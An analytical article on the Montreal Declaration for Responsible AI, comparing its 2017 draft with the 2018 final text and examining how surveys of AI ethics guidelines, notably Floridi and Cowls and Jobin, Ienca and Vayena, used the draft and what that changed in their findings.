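# The Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI in surveys of AI ethics guidelines

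## The Montreal Declaration and its two versions

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles for building and using AI. The Université de Montréal launched it on 4 December 2018, thirteen months after announcing a draft with seven principles. The Declaration is an AI ethics guideline, a document in which an organisation states principles or values for developing and using AI. Governments, companies, professional bodies and universities published so many of these in the late 2010s that scholars began to compare them, mainly to find out whether the guidelines agree. Several of the best-known comparisons include the Declaration, but some early ones used the draft, which differs enough from the final text that using it can change a comparison's results.

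### Authors, readers and legal standing

The university ran the project with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agencies. Two professors at the university, the political philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac and Christophe Abrassart, who teaches design, led the work. Their *Démarche et méthodologie* (2018) lists nine authors for the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan. The final text, Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), credits eighteen people, including all nine drafters. Most of the eighteen were professors at Quebec universities. One of them, Joëlle Pineau of McGill University, also directed Facebook's AI lab in Montreal.

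The team wrote for any person, organisation or company that wants to take part in responsible AI development, including people who want to contest bad uses of AI or alert the public to them. It also wrote for politicians, whom it asked to put a framework in place quickly and to anticipate serious risks. The policy recommendations accompanying the principles are for a narrower audience, the people and bodies developing AI in Quebec and Canada.

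The Declaration is soft law, meaning norms that guide conduct without legally binding anyone. Dilhac said so in testimony to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons, reproduced on openparliament.ca, and compared the Declaration with the Helsinki Declaration, the World Medical Association's principles for research on human subjects. Dilhac hoped that legislators and standards bodies would turn the principles into firmer rules. The launch notice from Mila, Montreal's AI research institute, *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), invites all citizens to sign the Declaration.

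### The consultation

The draft came out on 3 November 2017, at the close of a two-day forum on socially responsible AI in Montreal's convention centre. According to Dilhac and Abrassart, its only purpose was to start a public discussion, and its drafters deliberately kept the wording simple and consensual so that the public could interpret it and add to it. Similarities between the draft and other guidelines are weak evidence of convergence (different guidelines naming the same principles), because its nine drafters set out to write sentences that hardly anyone would dispute.

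The project usually reports that the consultation had 15 deliberation workshops over three months and more than 500 participants, as in Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. The participants were a mix of citizens, experts and stakeholders such as unions and companies. The interim report, Université de Montréal's *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018), puts the workshops between February and April 2018, but the December report gives almost the same totals for a period that ends in October on one page and in November on another. Dilhac told the parliamentary committee that there were more than 20 events over eight months, some of them in Paris and Brussels. The usual figures most likely describe the winter workshops, since the team had already published those figures by June. Other people answered an online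 questionnaire or sent in written submissions, and in October about 50 union officials and employees spent a day on AI and work, an event listed in Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*.

The workshops took two forms, "citizen cafés" in public libraries and full-day sessions. Organisers first explained what AI is and what ethical questions it raises. Participants then split into groups of five to eight, each with a facilitator, and discussed a short scenario set in 2025. In one, an elderly woman called Soline can stay at home because a robot monitors her dementia, prepares her pills and talks with her, and her family can inspect every interaction at any time. The group asked whether the robot relieved relatives and medical staff of their responsibility, and whether Soline really wanted her family to know everything. Each group then worked back from 2025 to propose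 what Quebec should do in the next couple of years. One group discussing health proposed that research programmes support open-source algorithms, to cut costs and increase transparency. In another scenario, a smart refrigerator and a couple's watches sent data on their sleep and diet to a health insurer, and the group wanted an overhaul of consumer protection law.

Dilhac and Abrassart defend this format with a theorem from Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. He showed that a group judges more accurately than an individual, and improves as it grows, if each member is more likely than not to be right and members do not communicate. The organisers gave up the second condition to secure the first. Moderated discussion, with good information supplied beforehand, should make each participant more competent. Because discussion only works in small groups, they used many small groups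 instead of one large one. The trade is reasonable, although the theorem no longer guarantees the result once participants talk to each other.

Université de Montréal's *Les délibérations en un coup d'œil* (2018), a short summary of the winter sessions, covers 45 tables: 12 on health, 11 on smart cities and connected objects, 9 on education, 8 on the courts and predictive policing, and 5 on work. Of the seven draft principles, responsibility came up most often as the priority, followed by autonomy and privacy, then well-being, knowledge and justice. Although this was a soft-law exercise, participants at every table agreed on the need for legal provisions, as well as training for everyone and independent bodies to oversee AI.

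They also raised matters that the seven principles covered badly or not at all. The June summary drew on these to suggest new principles of diversity, equity, prudence and transparency, with the environment as a further theme. Dilhac and Abrassart's December account lists the same candidates, but makes environmental sustainability a proposed principle and replaces transparency with "explicability or justifiability". All of them except transparency became separate principles in the final text. So did solidarity, which is on neither list. Its most likely origin is a recurring wish, under the heading of well-being, for good human relationships between professionals and the people they serve.

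The team did not treat the workshops as a vote. Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge that the Declaration does not simply transcribe what participants said, and that the choice of principles also reflected a concern for balance, coherence and coverage of the most pressing issues. Participants also had the seven principles in front of them from the start, so they were unlikely to produce a list based on very different values. Still, the largest changes between the two versions follow complaints that participants made in the workshops.

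### From seven principles to ten

The draft gives each principle one sentence, while the final text gives each a general statement followed by numbered clauses. The English version has 62 clauses in total, which Dilhac rounded to 60 when speaking to the committee. The table's left column is a slightly shortened translation of the interim report's French.

| 2017 draft | 2018 Declaration | What changed |
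|---|---|---|
| **Well-being.** AI should ultimately aim at the well-being of all sentient beings. | **1. Well-being.** AI must permit the well-being of all sentient beings to grow. | Kept |
| **Autonomy.** AI should foster the autonomy of all human beings and responsibly control that of computer systems. | **2. Respect for autonomy.** AI must respect people's autonomy and increase their control over their lives and surroundings. | Kept and renamed; the half about computer systems is gone |
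| **Justice.** AI should promote justice and seek to eliminate discrimination, for instance by gender, age, ability, origin or religion. | **6. Equity.** AI must contribute to a just and equitable society. **7. Diversity inclusion.** AI must be compatible with social and cultural diversity and must not narrow people's choice of lifestyle. | Split in two |
| **Privacy.** AI should offer guarantees of privacy and let users see their personal data and the kinds of information an algorithm uses. | **3. Protection of privacy and intimacy.** AI and data-collection systems must not intrude on privacy and intimacy. | Kept, renamed and widened to intimacy |
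| **Knowledge.** AI should promote critical thinking and protect people from propaganda and manipulation. | No principle of its own. Critical thinking and propaganda appear in clauses under autonomy. | Absorbed |
| **Democracy.** AI should foster informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate. | **5. Democratic participation.** AI must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and subject to democratic scrutiny, debate and control. | Renamed, with a different demand |
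| **Responsibility.** Those developing AI should take responsibility by working against its risks. | **9. Responsibility.** AI must not lessen human responsibility when people have decisions to make. | Kept, with a different demand |
| None | **4. Solidarity.** AI must be compatible with bonds of solidarity among people and generations. | Added |
| None | **8. Prudence.** Everyone involved in AI development must anticipate harmful consequences and act to avoid them. | Added; takes over the draft's duty to work against risks |
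| None | **10. Sustainable development.** AI must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability. | Added |

The most obvious difference is that the final text has separate principles for solidarity and the environment, while the draft has no principle of solidarity and does not mention the environment. Dilhac, the Declaration's chief author, told the parliamentary committee that solidarity was absent from other documents, so a survey that used the draft would have missed what he thought most distinctive about the Declaration.

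Changes are easier to miss where a principle kept its name. The "democracy" principle called in 2017 for AI to be good for democratic life, and in 2018 for democratic institutions to have control over AI. The 2018 version, the longest of the ten principles, also took up the workshops' interest in transparency, although democracy came last of the seven in the summary's chart of participants' priorities. "Responsibility" shifted as well, from what developers owe the public to the requirement that a human being answer for decisions. That fits most participants' view that AI should remain a tool and that a human should have the last word.

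Some minor wording differences can confuse anyone comparing the texts. The draft uses "should" throughout, while the English final text mostly uses "must", which makes the final text sound more like a regulation than it is. The eighth principle is called "caution" in the table of contents and "prudence" in the heading of the same PDF.

Université de Montréal says the last of the ten principles matters as much as the first, although circumstances can give one more weight than another. Dilhac gave the example of privacy, which can count for less in medicine if using patients' data improves their health and they consent. The university also says the whole text remains open to revision.

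### Why scholars began to compare guidelines

Many similar documents had already appeared by the time the Declaration came out. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, produced the 23 Asilomar principles, which more than 1,200 researchers signed. The IEEE, a large engineering association, published the second version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* late that year, and French and British reports on AI strategy followed in spring 2018. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a catalogue of such documents, has many entries dated 2018. Some members of the public asked the Montreal team whether there were already too many manifestos on AI ethics.

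One reason to compare guidelines was the risk of "ethics shopping", which the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body to the European Commission, warned of in March 2018. According to Dilhac and Abrassart, the danger was that without coordination the ethical harms of AI would move to the parts of the world with the least demanding standards. They also feared that talk of ethics would become banal. A more hopeful reason was that if groups in different countries arrived at the same principles independently, those principles might serve as a basis for common rules. Dilhac and Abrassart already saw convergence among the guidelines they knew, and their project made a small comparison too. Université de Montréal's *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA* (2018) includes a count of key concepts in seven documents.

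Scholars have surveyed AI ethics guidelines in three ways. One is synthesis, which merges the principles from a handful of prominent documents into one shorter list. The list is easy to remember and use, but it depends on which documents the author picks and how readily the author treats two differently worded principles as the same.

Counting principles requires many documents, so researchers usually begin with a scoping review, a search by a stated procedure that maps what the documents on a subject contain. They then code the texts, labelling passages by theme, and report how many documents mention each theme. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 116 soft-law documents this way for the Council of Europe. Other researchers can check and repeat a count, and it shows which principles are common and which are rare. But it does not reliably distinguish documents that use the same word for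 different things. A coder looking for "democracy" would record it in both versions of the Montreal text, despite the reversal between them.

Close reading can catch that sort of thing. The scholar studies one guideline, or a few, and asks what it would commit anyone to, what it leaves out and whose interests it serves. But reading one document carefully teaches the scholar little about the other hundred.

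### The four principles of medical ethics

A synthesis needs a set of headings to group its material under, and medicine already had one. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, set out four principles that have been standard in the field since. Beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's good, which includes weighing a treatment's benefits against its risks. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm. Autonomy means respecting the decisions of patients who are able to decide for themselves, which is why doctors must obtain informed consent. Justice is the fair distribution of care, and of its costs and risks, among everyone who might need it.

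Dilhac and Abrassart show how these principles carry over to AI with the example of Melody, a medical chatbot that suggests diagnoses on a phone from the symptoms a user describes. Where doctors are scarce, Melody could do a lot of good (beneficence), but a user who follows a wrong diagnosis may become seriously ill (non-maleficence). Melody cannot make sure that the user has understood the diagnosis or how urgent it is, so informed choice is in doubt (autonomy). Money spent on chatbots could also go towards training more doctors, so that everyone can see one (justice). Dilhac and Abrassart also ask who is responsible when Melody makes a mistake, which the four principles do not settle. This is usually easy to say when a doctor makes the mistake, but with Melody it might be the developer, the company that profits from the product or the body that certified it.

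## Comparing six documents: AI4People and the five principles of Floridi and Cowls

AI4People was a European forum on the social effects of AI. Atomium, the European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy in Brussels, launched it in February 2018 with a scientific committee of twelve experts, nearly all working in Europe. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, chaired the committee, and Josh Cowls, also at Oxford, was its rapporteur. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues reported the results in *AI4People* (2018), an article for European policymakers that ends with 20 recommendations. One is for an EU agency to supervise AI products, perhaps modelled on the European Medicines Agency.

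The committee wanted an ethical basis for these recommendations without writing another list of principles, so it merged six existing lists, including Montreal's, into five principles. Four are Beauchamp and Childress's principles of medical ethics. The fifth, explicability, requires that people can understand how an AI system works and say who is responsible for it, a question left unanswered in the case of Melody, the medical chatbot. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) later presented the synthesis as a separate study and described the method in more detail.

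The journal *Minds and Machines* accepted Floridi and colleagues' article on 2 November 2018 and published it on 26 November, eight days before the launch of the final Declaration, so they could only have used the draft. Floridi and Cowls could have switched to the final text in 2019, but did not.

### Six documents, 47 principles

Floridi and Cowls selected documents using three criteria. A document had to be less than three years old and deal with AI's effects on society as a whole, which ruled out guidelines for a single industry. It also had to come from an authoritative organisation that had at least national scope and brought together different kinds of stakeholder.

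These criteria leave a lot to judgement. A House of Lords committee is not obviously a multi-stakeholder organisation, and a project led by one university and supported by provincial research funds may not have national scope. Floridi and Cowls do not describe a search, so a reader cannot tell which other documents would have qualified. They sought high-profile documents, and six is a reasonable number for a synthesis, but this selection cannot be used to estimate how common a principle is.

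| Document | What Floridi and Cowls counted | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | 23, minus 5 about research | 18 |
| Montreal draft, November 2017 | All | 7 |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design*, second version, December 2017 | The general principles | 5 |
| European Group on Ethics, statement on AI, March 2018 | The ethical principles | 9 |
| House of Lords AI committee, April 2018 | Its "overarching principles" | 5 |
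| Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups, 2018 | The first, sixth and seventh of 8 tenets | 3 |
| **Total** | | **47** |

Both papers give the total of 47 principles and explain the exclusions, but neither gives a count for every document. The other five documents have 40 principles, which leaves 7 for Montreal. With the ten principles of the 2018 Declaration, the total would have been 50. This is consistent with the footnotes. Floridi and colleagues used the principles that were public on 1 May 2018, and Floridi and Cowls repeat that note a year later. They still describe the Declaration as open for comments, about half a year after the university had published the final text. Yet they had updated other parts of the article, which discusses OECD principles from 2019. The old Montreal text seems to be left over from the earlier paper rather than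 a deliberate choice.

### Where the draft's sentences went

Floridi and Cowls started from the four principles of medical ethics instead of deriving their headings from the documents. They did so because they considered bioethics the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics, since both deal with new kinds of agents, patients and environments. They then looked for each principle in the six texts. A table marks the headings that each document touches on, and the prose quotes examples, but they did not publish a list showing which of the 47 principles went under which heading. The Montreal quotations come from four of the draft's seven principles.

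Floridi and Cowls place the draft's well-being principle under beneficence. They quote its phrase "the well-being of all sentient creatures" next to the IEEE's call to put human well-being first, and conclude that the documents agree on the well-being of "people and the planet", which leaves out any specific mention of animals. Université de Montréal considered the reference to sentient beings one of the draft's most original elements, because none of the seven reports in its own comparison mentioned animal welfare. Syntheses tend to lose such elements because they keep what documents share, so a principle found in only one document becomes an example of a blander one.

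Under the draft's principle of responsibility, developers should work against the risks of their innovations. Floridi and Cowls group this principle under non-maleficence, along with Asilomar's warnings about an AI arms race and self-improving systems. They also place privacy there, which they find as a principle in five of the six documents. That placement is open to dispute, because Floridi and colleagues observe in the AI4People article that the documents tie privacy to people's access to their data and control over its use, which seems to fit autonomy at least as well.

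The draft was unusually helpful on autonomy because it called for AI developers both to promote the autonomy of human beings and to control that of computer systems. Floridi and colleagues italicize both verbs, and from this and similar passages they derive a "decide-to-delegate" model. People may hand decisions to a machine, but they should keep the power to choose which ones and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. The final text omits the half about computers, so it would have given the model less support.

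Under justice, Floridi and colleagues quote the draft Declaration's aim of eliminating "all types of discrimination". They acknowledge that justice in the six documents variously means correcting past wrongs such as discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, or preventing new harms to social structures. Two documents can therefore both count as supporting justice while setting different goals.

Neither paper discusses the remaining two draft principles, knowledge and democracy, or explains where they belong, although Floridi and Cowls maintain that the five principles capture all 47. Knowledge could go under autonomy, since propaganda and manipulation interfere with people's ability to decide for themselves. Democracy is harder to place because the medical principles govern what doctors and health systems owe to patients and barely cover what citizens and governments owe one another.

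### How much agreement the framework shows

Floridi and Cowls call the overlap among the six documents "impressive and reassuring". In their table of the documents and the five principles, 27 of the 30 cells are marked. Montreal, Asilomar, the European Group and the House of Lords committee are marked for all five principles, the Partnership for four and the IEEE for three.

The headings are so broad, though, that a high score was likely. If Floridi and Cowls had used the 2018 Declaration, they would presumably have put solidarity, equity and diversity under justice, prudence under non-maleficence, and the environment under beneficence, where they had already put the European Group's principle of sustainability. The framework would have accommodated three additional principles without any change, so it is robust but not very sensitive to what the documents contain.

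In its own comparison, the Université de Montréal team also found the documents strikingly similar. It took 230 ethical recommendations from seven reports, including Asilomar's and the IEEE's, and labelled each with one or more of the seven values in the draft declaration. The team admitted that other analysts might have chosen different labels. If the material can be sorted both by Montreal's seven values and by the principles of medical ethics, then success with either set is weak evidence that AI ethics has that structure. The team also noticed a disagreement that Floridi and Cowls's table does not record. Asilomar and the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, leaned towards self-regulation by companies, while the French and British reports wanted a larger role for public institutions.

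The same caution applies to later lists. The blog post *MIT - unified framework of five principles in AI society* (2026) says that recently published principles agree with the five, which it considers even more important now that generative AI is advancing. This agreement is unsurprising, given how broad the five headings are. A reader, Stephen Downes, replied that the work was ambitious but flawed.

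Both teams also worried about where their documents came from. Floridi and Cowls note that all six came from either initiatives with global scope or Western liberal democracies, and that the framework would benefit from the perspectives of other regions, especially China. Floridi and colleagues had already described their work as a European approach meant to complement others. Université de Montréal suggested that its seven reports might agree simply because they came from rich Western countries with similar democratic and liberal values. It also suggested that organisations might avoid divisive subjects in reports meant to unite people, or that people might really agree about AI. Neither comparison can distinguish between these explanations. To do so, a scholar would need to study documents from societies with different values and check whether agreement held once the principles became more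 specific.

### Explicability, and whether Montreal had it

Floridi and Cowls define explicability as intelligibility (how does the system work?) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). They argue that the doctor and the patient are clearly distinct in medicine, whereas with AI a small fraction of humanity builds systems that transform everyone else's lives, and the same person may be on either side depending on the circumstances.

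They also argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. People need to understand what a system does to tell whether it does good or harm, and they need to know how it would act in their place to decide sensibly what to delegate to it. Justice requires that someone can be held accountable when a system causes serious harm, which requires some understanding of why the harm happened.

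These are good reasons to value explicability, but they all treat it as a means to the other principles, so they don't show that it belongs beside them as a fifth. The definition also combines intelligibility and accountability, though a system can have one without the other. A bank might accept full liability for a credit model that nobody understands, and a government office might use a scoring rule that anyone can read but no official will answer for. The OECD separates the two, with one principle for transparency and explainability and another for accountability.

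Montreal's mark in the explicability column is doubtful. Floridi and Cowls say that all six documents refer to the need to understand AI's decision-making and hold it to account, and they give the terms that five of them use, such as "intelligibility" for the House of Lords committee and "transparency" for Asilomar. They give no term for Montreal, and neither does the AI4People article. The European Group's term also changes from "accountability" in the 2018 article to "transparency" in the 2019 one.

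The draft comes closest to intelligibility in its privacy principle, which would let users see their personal data and the kinds of information an algorithm uses, but not how it reaches a decision. The case for accountability may rest on a translation. Meetup's *AI Ethics*, an event page for a public discussion of the draft, lists the seventh value as "accountability", while the Montreal Declaration website has "responsibility". Whichever word they read, Floridi and Cowls had already used the sentence under it, which asks developers to work against risks, as evidence for non-maleficence.

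People in the consultation discussed openness when commenting on the draft, but its seven sentences do not mention it. Martin Gibert's *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus*, the part of the project's 2018 report on the online questionnaire, lists "publicité", probably meaning openness to public view, as a theme under both knowledge and democracy. The mark is too generous for the text that Floridi and Cowls used, but it would be right for the 2018 Declaration, which requires AI to be intelligible under its principle of democratic participation.

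### Who else had solidarity

Both papers call the European Group "unique among the documents" in wanting to defend solidarity, including mutual assistance through social insurance and healthcare. That was correct for the draft of the Montreal Declaration that they compared. Gibert lists solidarity as a theme under justice, so it came up in the online consultation, but it was not in the draft. The 2018 Declaration then gave solidarity its own principle, which made the claim out of date eight days after the AI4People article appeared. Floridi and Cowls repeated the claim the following year.

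Dilhac made the opposite mistake when he told MPs, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that other documents lacked solidarity. The European Group had published a principle named "Justice, equity and solidarity" in March 2018. Dilhac may have meant only that no other document had a separate principle for solidarity.

Floridi and colleagues suggested that the European Group's emphasis on social support might reflect geopolitics, since the Group is a European body. But the Montreal Declaration adopts solidarity too, which makes this explanation somewhat less convincing, or at least shows that the concern was not only European.

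### The claimed route to the European Union and the OECD

Floridi and Cowls report that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI largely adopted the framework in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, and that these guidelines then influenced the OECD's recommendation on AI, which reached 42 countries. They disclose that Floridi chaired AI4People and was a member of the expert group, and they list Google and Facebook among the funders of his work. Floridi was in a good position to know how the expert group had arrived at its principles, but he also had an interest in the framework's success.

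The wording of the expert group's principles supports the claim about the group. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) lists the four principles the group settled on as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. "Explicability" is a rare word, and the other three are recognisably principles of medical ethics in plainer language. Beneficence is missing, although Floridi and Cowls mark the group as covering all five of their principles. This may be because they cite the group's draft of December 2018.

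The link to the OECD has less support. The OECD also has five principles, but they group the ideas differently. One joins well-being to economic growth and sustainability, another joins fairness to human-centred values, a third covers robustness and safety, and the remaining two each cover half of explicability. They overlap with the framework in substance, but any two lists from this period would be expected to overlap. Mittelstadt provides some corroboration, writing that both the OECD and the expert group endorsed AI4People's finding. But for the OECD he cites only its announcement of the new principles, and he was not a distant observer, since he worked at the same Oxford institute as Floridi and had written with him before.

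Even if the whole route is real, it is poor evidence of Montreal's influence. The draft supplied 7 of the 47 principles, and wherever Floridi and Cowls quote it, they also quote similar passages from other documents. Without it, they would almost certainly have arrived at the same five principles.

### Mittelstadt's objection to the medical analogy

Brent Mittelstadt accepts that AI ethics guidelines have converged on principles similar to those of medical ethics, but argues that these principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks.

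Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to patients, a legal obligation to put their interests first. AI companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders, and nobody in AI development has the standing that patients have in medicine. Mittelstadt thinks this makes ethical decision-making competitive rather than cooperative. He considers the objection that hospitals also face financial pressure and that private companies develop many new treatments, but answers that strict regulation keeps such pressures from overriding patients' welfare, whereas the rules on AI, such as data protection law, cover only part of the problem.

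Medicine has also had a long time to work out good practice, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses that included the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable history. They may never meet the people their systems harm, and often no single person understands a whole system, which makes it hard to trace a failure to anyone's decision.

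Applying a principle also requires turning it into a rule. Hospitals rarely reason directly from "beneficence" and instead rely on ethics committees, institutional policies and precedents. Methods for building values into AI design exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not justify the particular rules people derive from it, a point that bears on every survey of guidelines. Two developers can both endorse fairness but have different, defensible ideas of what it is, a disagreement that the shared word conceals. Their systems may then treat people differently.

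A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer who breaks a professional association's code may be expelled from the association but can carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on engineers' and students' decisions. He also cites a meta-analysis that found that codes reduce unethical behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture.

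Mittelstadt therefore proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition, and holding businesses as well as individuals accountable for ethical failures. He also wants researchers to study real commercial systems case by case, so that the field builds up precedents as medicine has.

The objection weakens Floridi and Cowls's case less than the title of Mittelstadt's paper suggests. Medical principles can be useful for sorting documents even if they are poor at controlling companies, and Floridi and Cowls present theirs as a framework within which others would develop laws and technical standards. They also concede that the documents often use similar terms "to mean different things". In the AI4People article, Floridi and colleagues had already asked for several of the institutions whose absence worries Mittelstadt, including an ombudsperson for complaints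 about unfair AI, a way to compensate people harmed by AI, and certification for AI professionals like that in medicine and law.

Floridi and Cowls find the convergence reassuring, while Mittelstadt thinks the principles stay empty until someone tests them on a real case. Mittelstadt has the better argument, since two documents can receive the same mark in Floridi and Cowls's table while making very different demands. He does allow one way for the principled approach to succeed, if AI ethics leads to regulation with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 meets that condition only in part, because it imposes legal duties on providers of high-risk systems but does not make them fiduciaries.

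## Counting principles across many guidelines: Jobin, Ienca and Vayena and later reviews

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected every AI ethics guideline they could find and measured how common each principle was. The three worked at the Swiss university ETH Zurich and wanted to know whether a global agreement on AI ethics was emerging.

### Finding and coding 84 documents

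No single database covered such documents, so the team searched in three ways. They first found 27 documents through four web pages that listed guidelines. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". They found 13 more documents by following every link in the first 30 results for each phrase, and another 15 by going down to the 200th result. Finally, they checked what the documents themselves cited and found 17 more. While analysing the texts, they kept watching for new ones until 23 April 2019 and added 12, for a total of 84.

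To be included, a document had to come from an institution, take a moral position on what people should do, and be written in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country produced any.

One researcher tagged every relevant passage, which gave 3,457 codes, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then drew on the ethics literature to group these codes into eleven principles. They do not report how often they agreed.

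Two of the Montreal Declaration's draft principles, democracy and knowledge, are not among the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues list. They treat "public deliberation and democratic processes" as a way of putting ethics into practice, and do the same with "education and training", the heading nearest to knowledge. Floridi and Cowls left the same two draft principles unplaced.

### Five principles in more than half the documents

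In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Ienca and Vayena (2020) repeated the count for the Council of Europe, using 116 documents and the same eleven categories. The table gives both sets of results.

| Principle | Examples of what it covers | Jobin and colleagues (of 84) | Ienca and Vayena (of 116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explainability, disclosure | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) |
| Justice and fairness | Non-discrimination, diversity, access, redress | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) |
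| Non-maleficence | Safety, security, precaution | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) |
| Responsibility | Accountability, liability | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) |
| Privacy | Personal information | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) |
| Beneficence | Well-being, common good | 41 (49%) | 58 (50%) |
| Freedom and autonomy | Consent, choice | 34 (40%) | 48 (41%) |
| Trust | Trustworthiness (2020 only) | 28 (33%) | 41 (35%) |
| Sustainability | Environment, energy | 14 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
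| Dignity | Dignity | 13 (15%) | 20 (17%) |
| Solidarity | Social security, cohesion | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) |

No principle appears in every document. Jobin and colleagues identify convergence on the five that appear in more than half: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. The number five depends on the more-than-half threshold. Beneficence appeared in 41 of 84 documents, two short of a majority. In 2020 it reached exactly half, which was still below the threshold.

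These principles only partly match the five of Floridi and Cowls. Justice and non-maleficence are on both lists, and Floridi and Cowls's explicability roughly combines transparency with responsibility. But beneficence and autonomy, two of the four principles they borrowed from medicine, appear in fewer than half of the 84 documents. Floridi and Cowls found nearly complete agreement partly because they looked at a few documents that tried to cover everything. A company's one-page list is more likely to mention transparency and leave out human well-being.

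### Four kinds of divergence

Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principle differ over what it means, why it matters, which issues or people it applies to, and how to carry it out. The documents differ in all four ways on transparency. Some call for developers to publish source code, while others call for them to disclose a system's limitations or how much they invest in AI. Most present transparency as a way to reduce harm, but some cite legal reasons or the need to win trust. Some apply it to automated decisions and others to the use of data. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly propose audits, whereas technical solutions come mostly from companies.

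Documents counted under the principle of responsibility can contradict one another. Several state that only humans can ultimately be responsible for what a machine does, while the software company Sage would hold AI itself accountable in much the way people are.

Principles such as fairness and privacy can also conflict in practice. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to remove bias from a system, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Counting how many documents mention each principle does not help developers choose between them.

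*Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* describes the surveys of this period as focused mainly on convergence. This description is fair to Floridi and Cowls but less fair to Jobin and colleagues, whose results are mostly about the disagreements. Other writers tend to quote the five principles and leave out the disagreements.

### Which Montreal text the team read

The Montreal text is the only document that Jobin and colleagues list under Canada. They found it through one of the four web pages and dated it 3 November 2017, the day the university announced the draft. However, they say they last visited the Declaration's website on 21 February 2019, eleven weeks after the final text came out. They did not publish a table of the principles they found in each document, so readers have to work out from their citations which version they used.

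They cite the Montreal text on discrimination, access to data, responsibility, privacy and beneficence. Under beneficence they quote "all sentient creatures", the draft's wording, where the 2018 Declaration has "beings". Under responsibility they cite it for attention to the processes that may lead to harm, which fits the draft's call for developers to work against risks. They do not cite it for the view that responsibility must stay with human beings, a view much closer to the 2018 principle.

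The count for solidarity is the best evidence that Jobin and colleagues did not read the 2018 Declaration. They counted six documents for this principle, and their discussion of it cites exactly six, from the European Group on Ethics, the European Commission's expert group, a Finnish ministry, the South Korean government, the union federation UNI Global and the network Women Leading in AI. The Montreal text is not among them, and they would have been very unlikely to leave out the 2018 Declaration if they had read it, because it has a principle called solidarity.

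A missing citation means less for the other principles. Jobin and colleagues do not cite the Montreal text under autonomy either, although both versions have an autonomy principle. But they cite only 26 of the 34 documents they counted there, so the Montreal text could easily be among the other eight. For sustainability, they cite 12 of the 14 documents they counted, and the Montreal text is again not among those cited. Overall, they almost certainly coded the draft, perhaps from a copy they had saved earlier.

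### Would the final text have changed the result?

Jobin and colleagues did not test this, but it can be checked from their totals. If they had coded the 2018 Declaration instead of the draft, solidarity would rise from 6 to 7 of the 84 documents (7% to 8%), and sustainability would rise at most from 14 to 15. Transparency might also gain one, since the 2018 text requires AI to be intelligible, as might non-maleficence, because of the principle of prudence. Beneficence would stay at 41 because the draft already counted towards it.

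If the final Declaration had been counted instead of the draft, the same five principles would lead and solidarity would still be last. Solidarity needed 37 more documents to reach a majority, and the final Declaration would have added only one. Using the draft therefore misrepresented the Montreal Declaration but didn't change the conclusion about guidelines in general. It had a larger effect on Floridi and Cowls, who had only six documents.

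### Documents that copy one another

A count like this is less impressive because many of the 84 documents are not separate judgements. The sample includes all six documents that AI4People merged, among them the Montreal draft, as well as AI4People itself and the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, which took over most of AI4People's principles. A principle in the Montreal draft could therefore count again in AI4People and a third time in the expert group's text. The repetition is somewhat weaker than this, because Jobin and colleagues analysed only AI4People's recommendations, its "action points".

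Including AI4People was odd, since the team's rules excluded academic articles and AI4People appeared in a philosophy journal. Vayena co-wrote both AI4People and the review. There is no sign that this affected the coding, but the overlap is another reason not to treat the two as independent confirmation of each other.

Some organisations also appear more than once in the sample. The AI Now Institute has three reports, and the IEEE, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and the US National Science and Technology Council have two each.

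Jobin and colleagues don't estimate how much double counting affects their results. In a rough worst case, AI4People, the expert group's guidelines and the seven repeat documents all mention every leading principle. Removing these nine would leave privacy in 38 of the remaining 75 documents, barely more than half, and each of the other four principles in at least 51. Obvious double counting therefore doesn't explain the convergence. This calculation can't correct for subtler borrowing, such as a company's lawyers reading Google's principles before writing their own, which was probably common.

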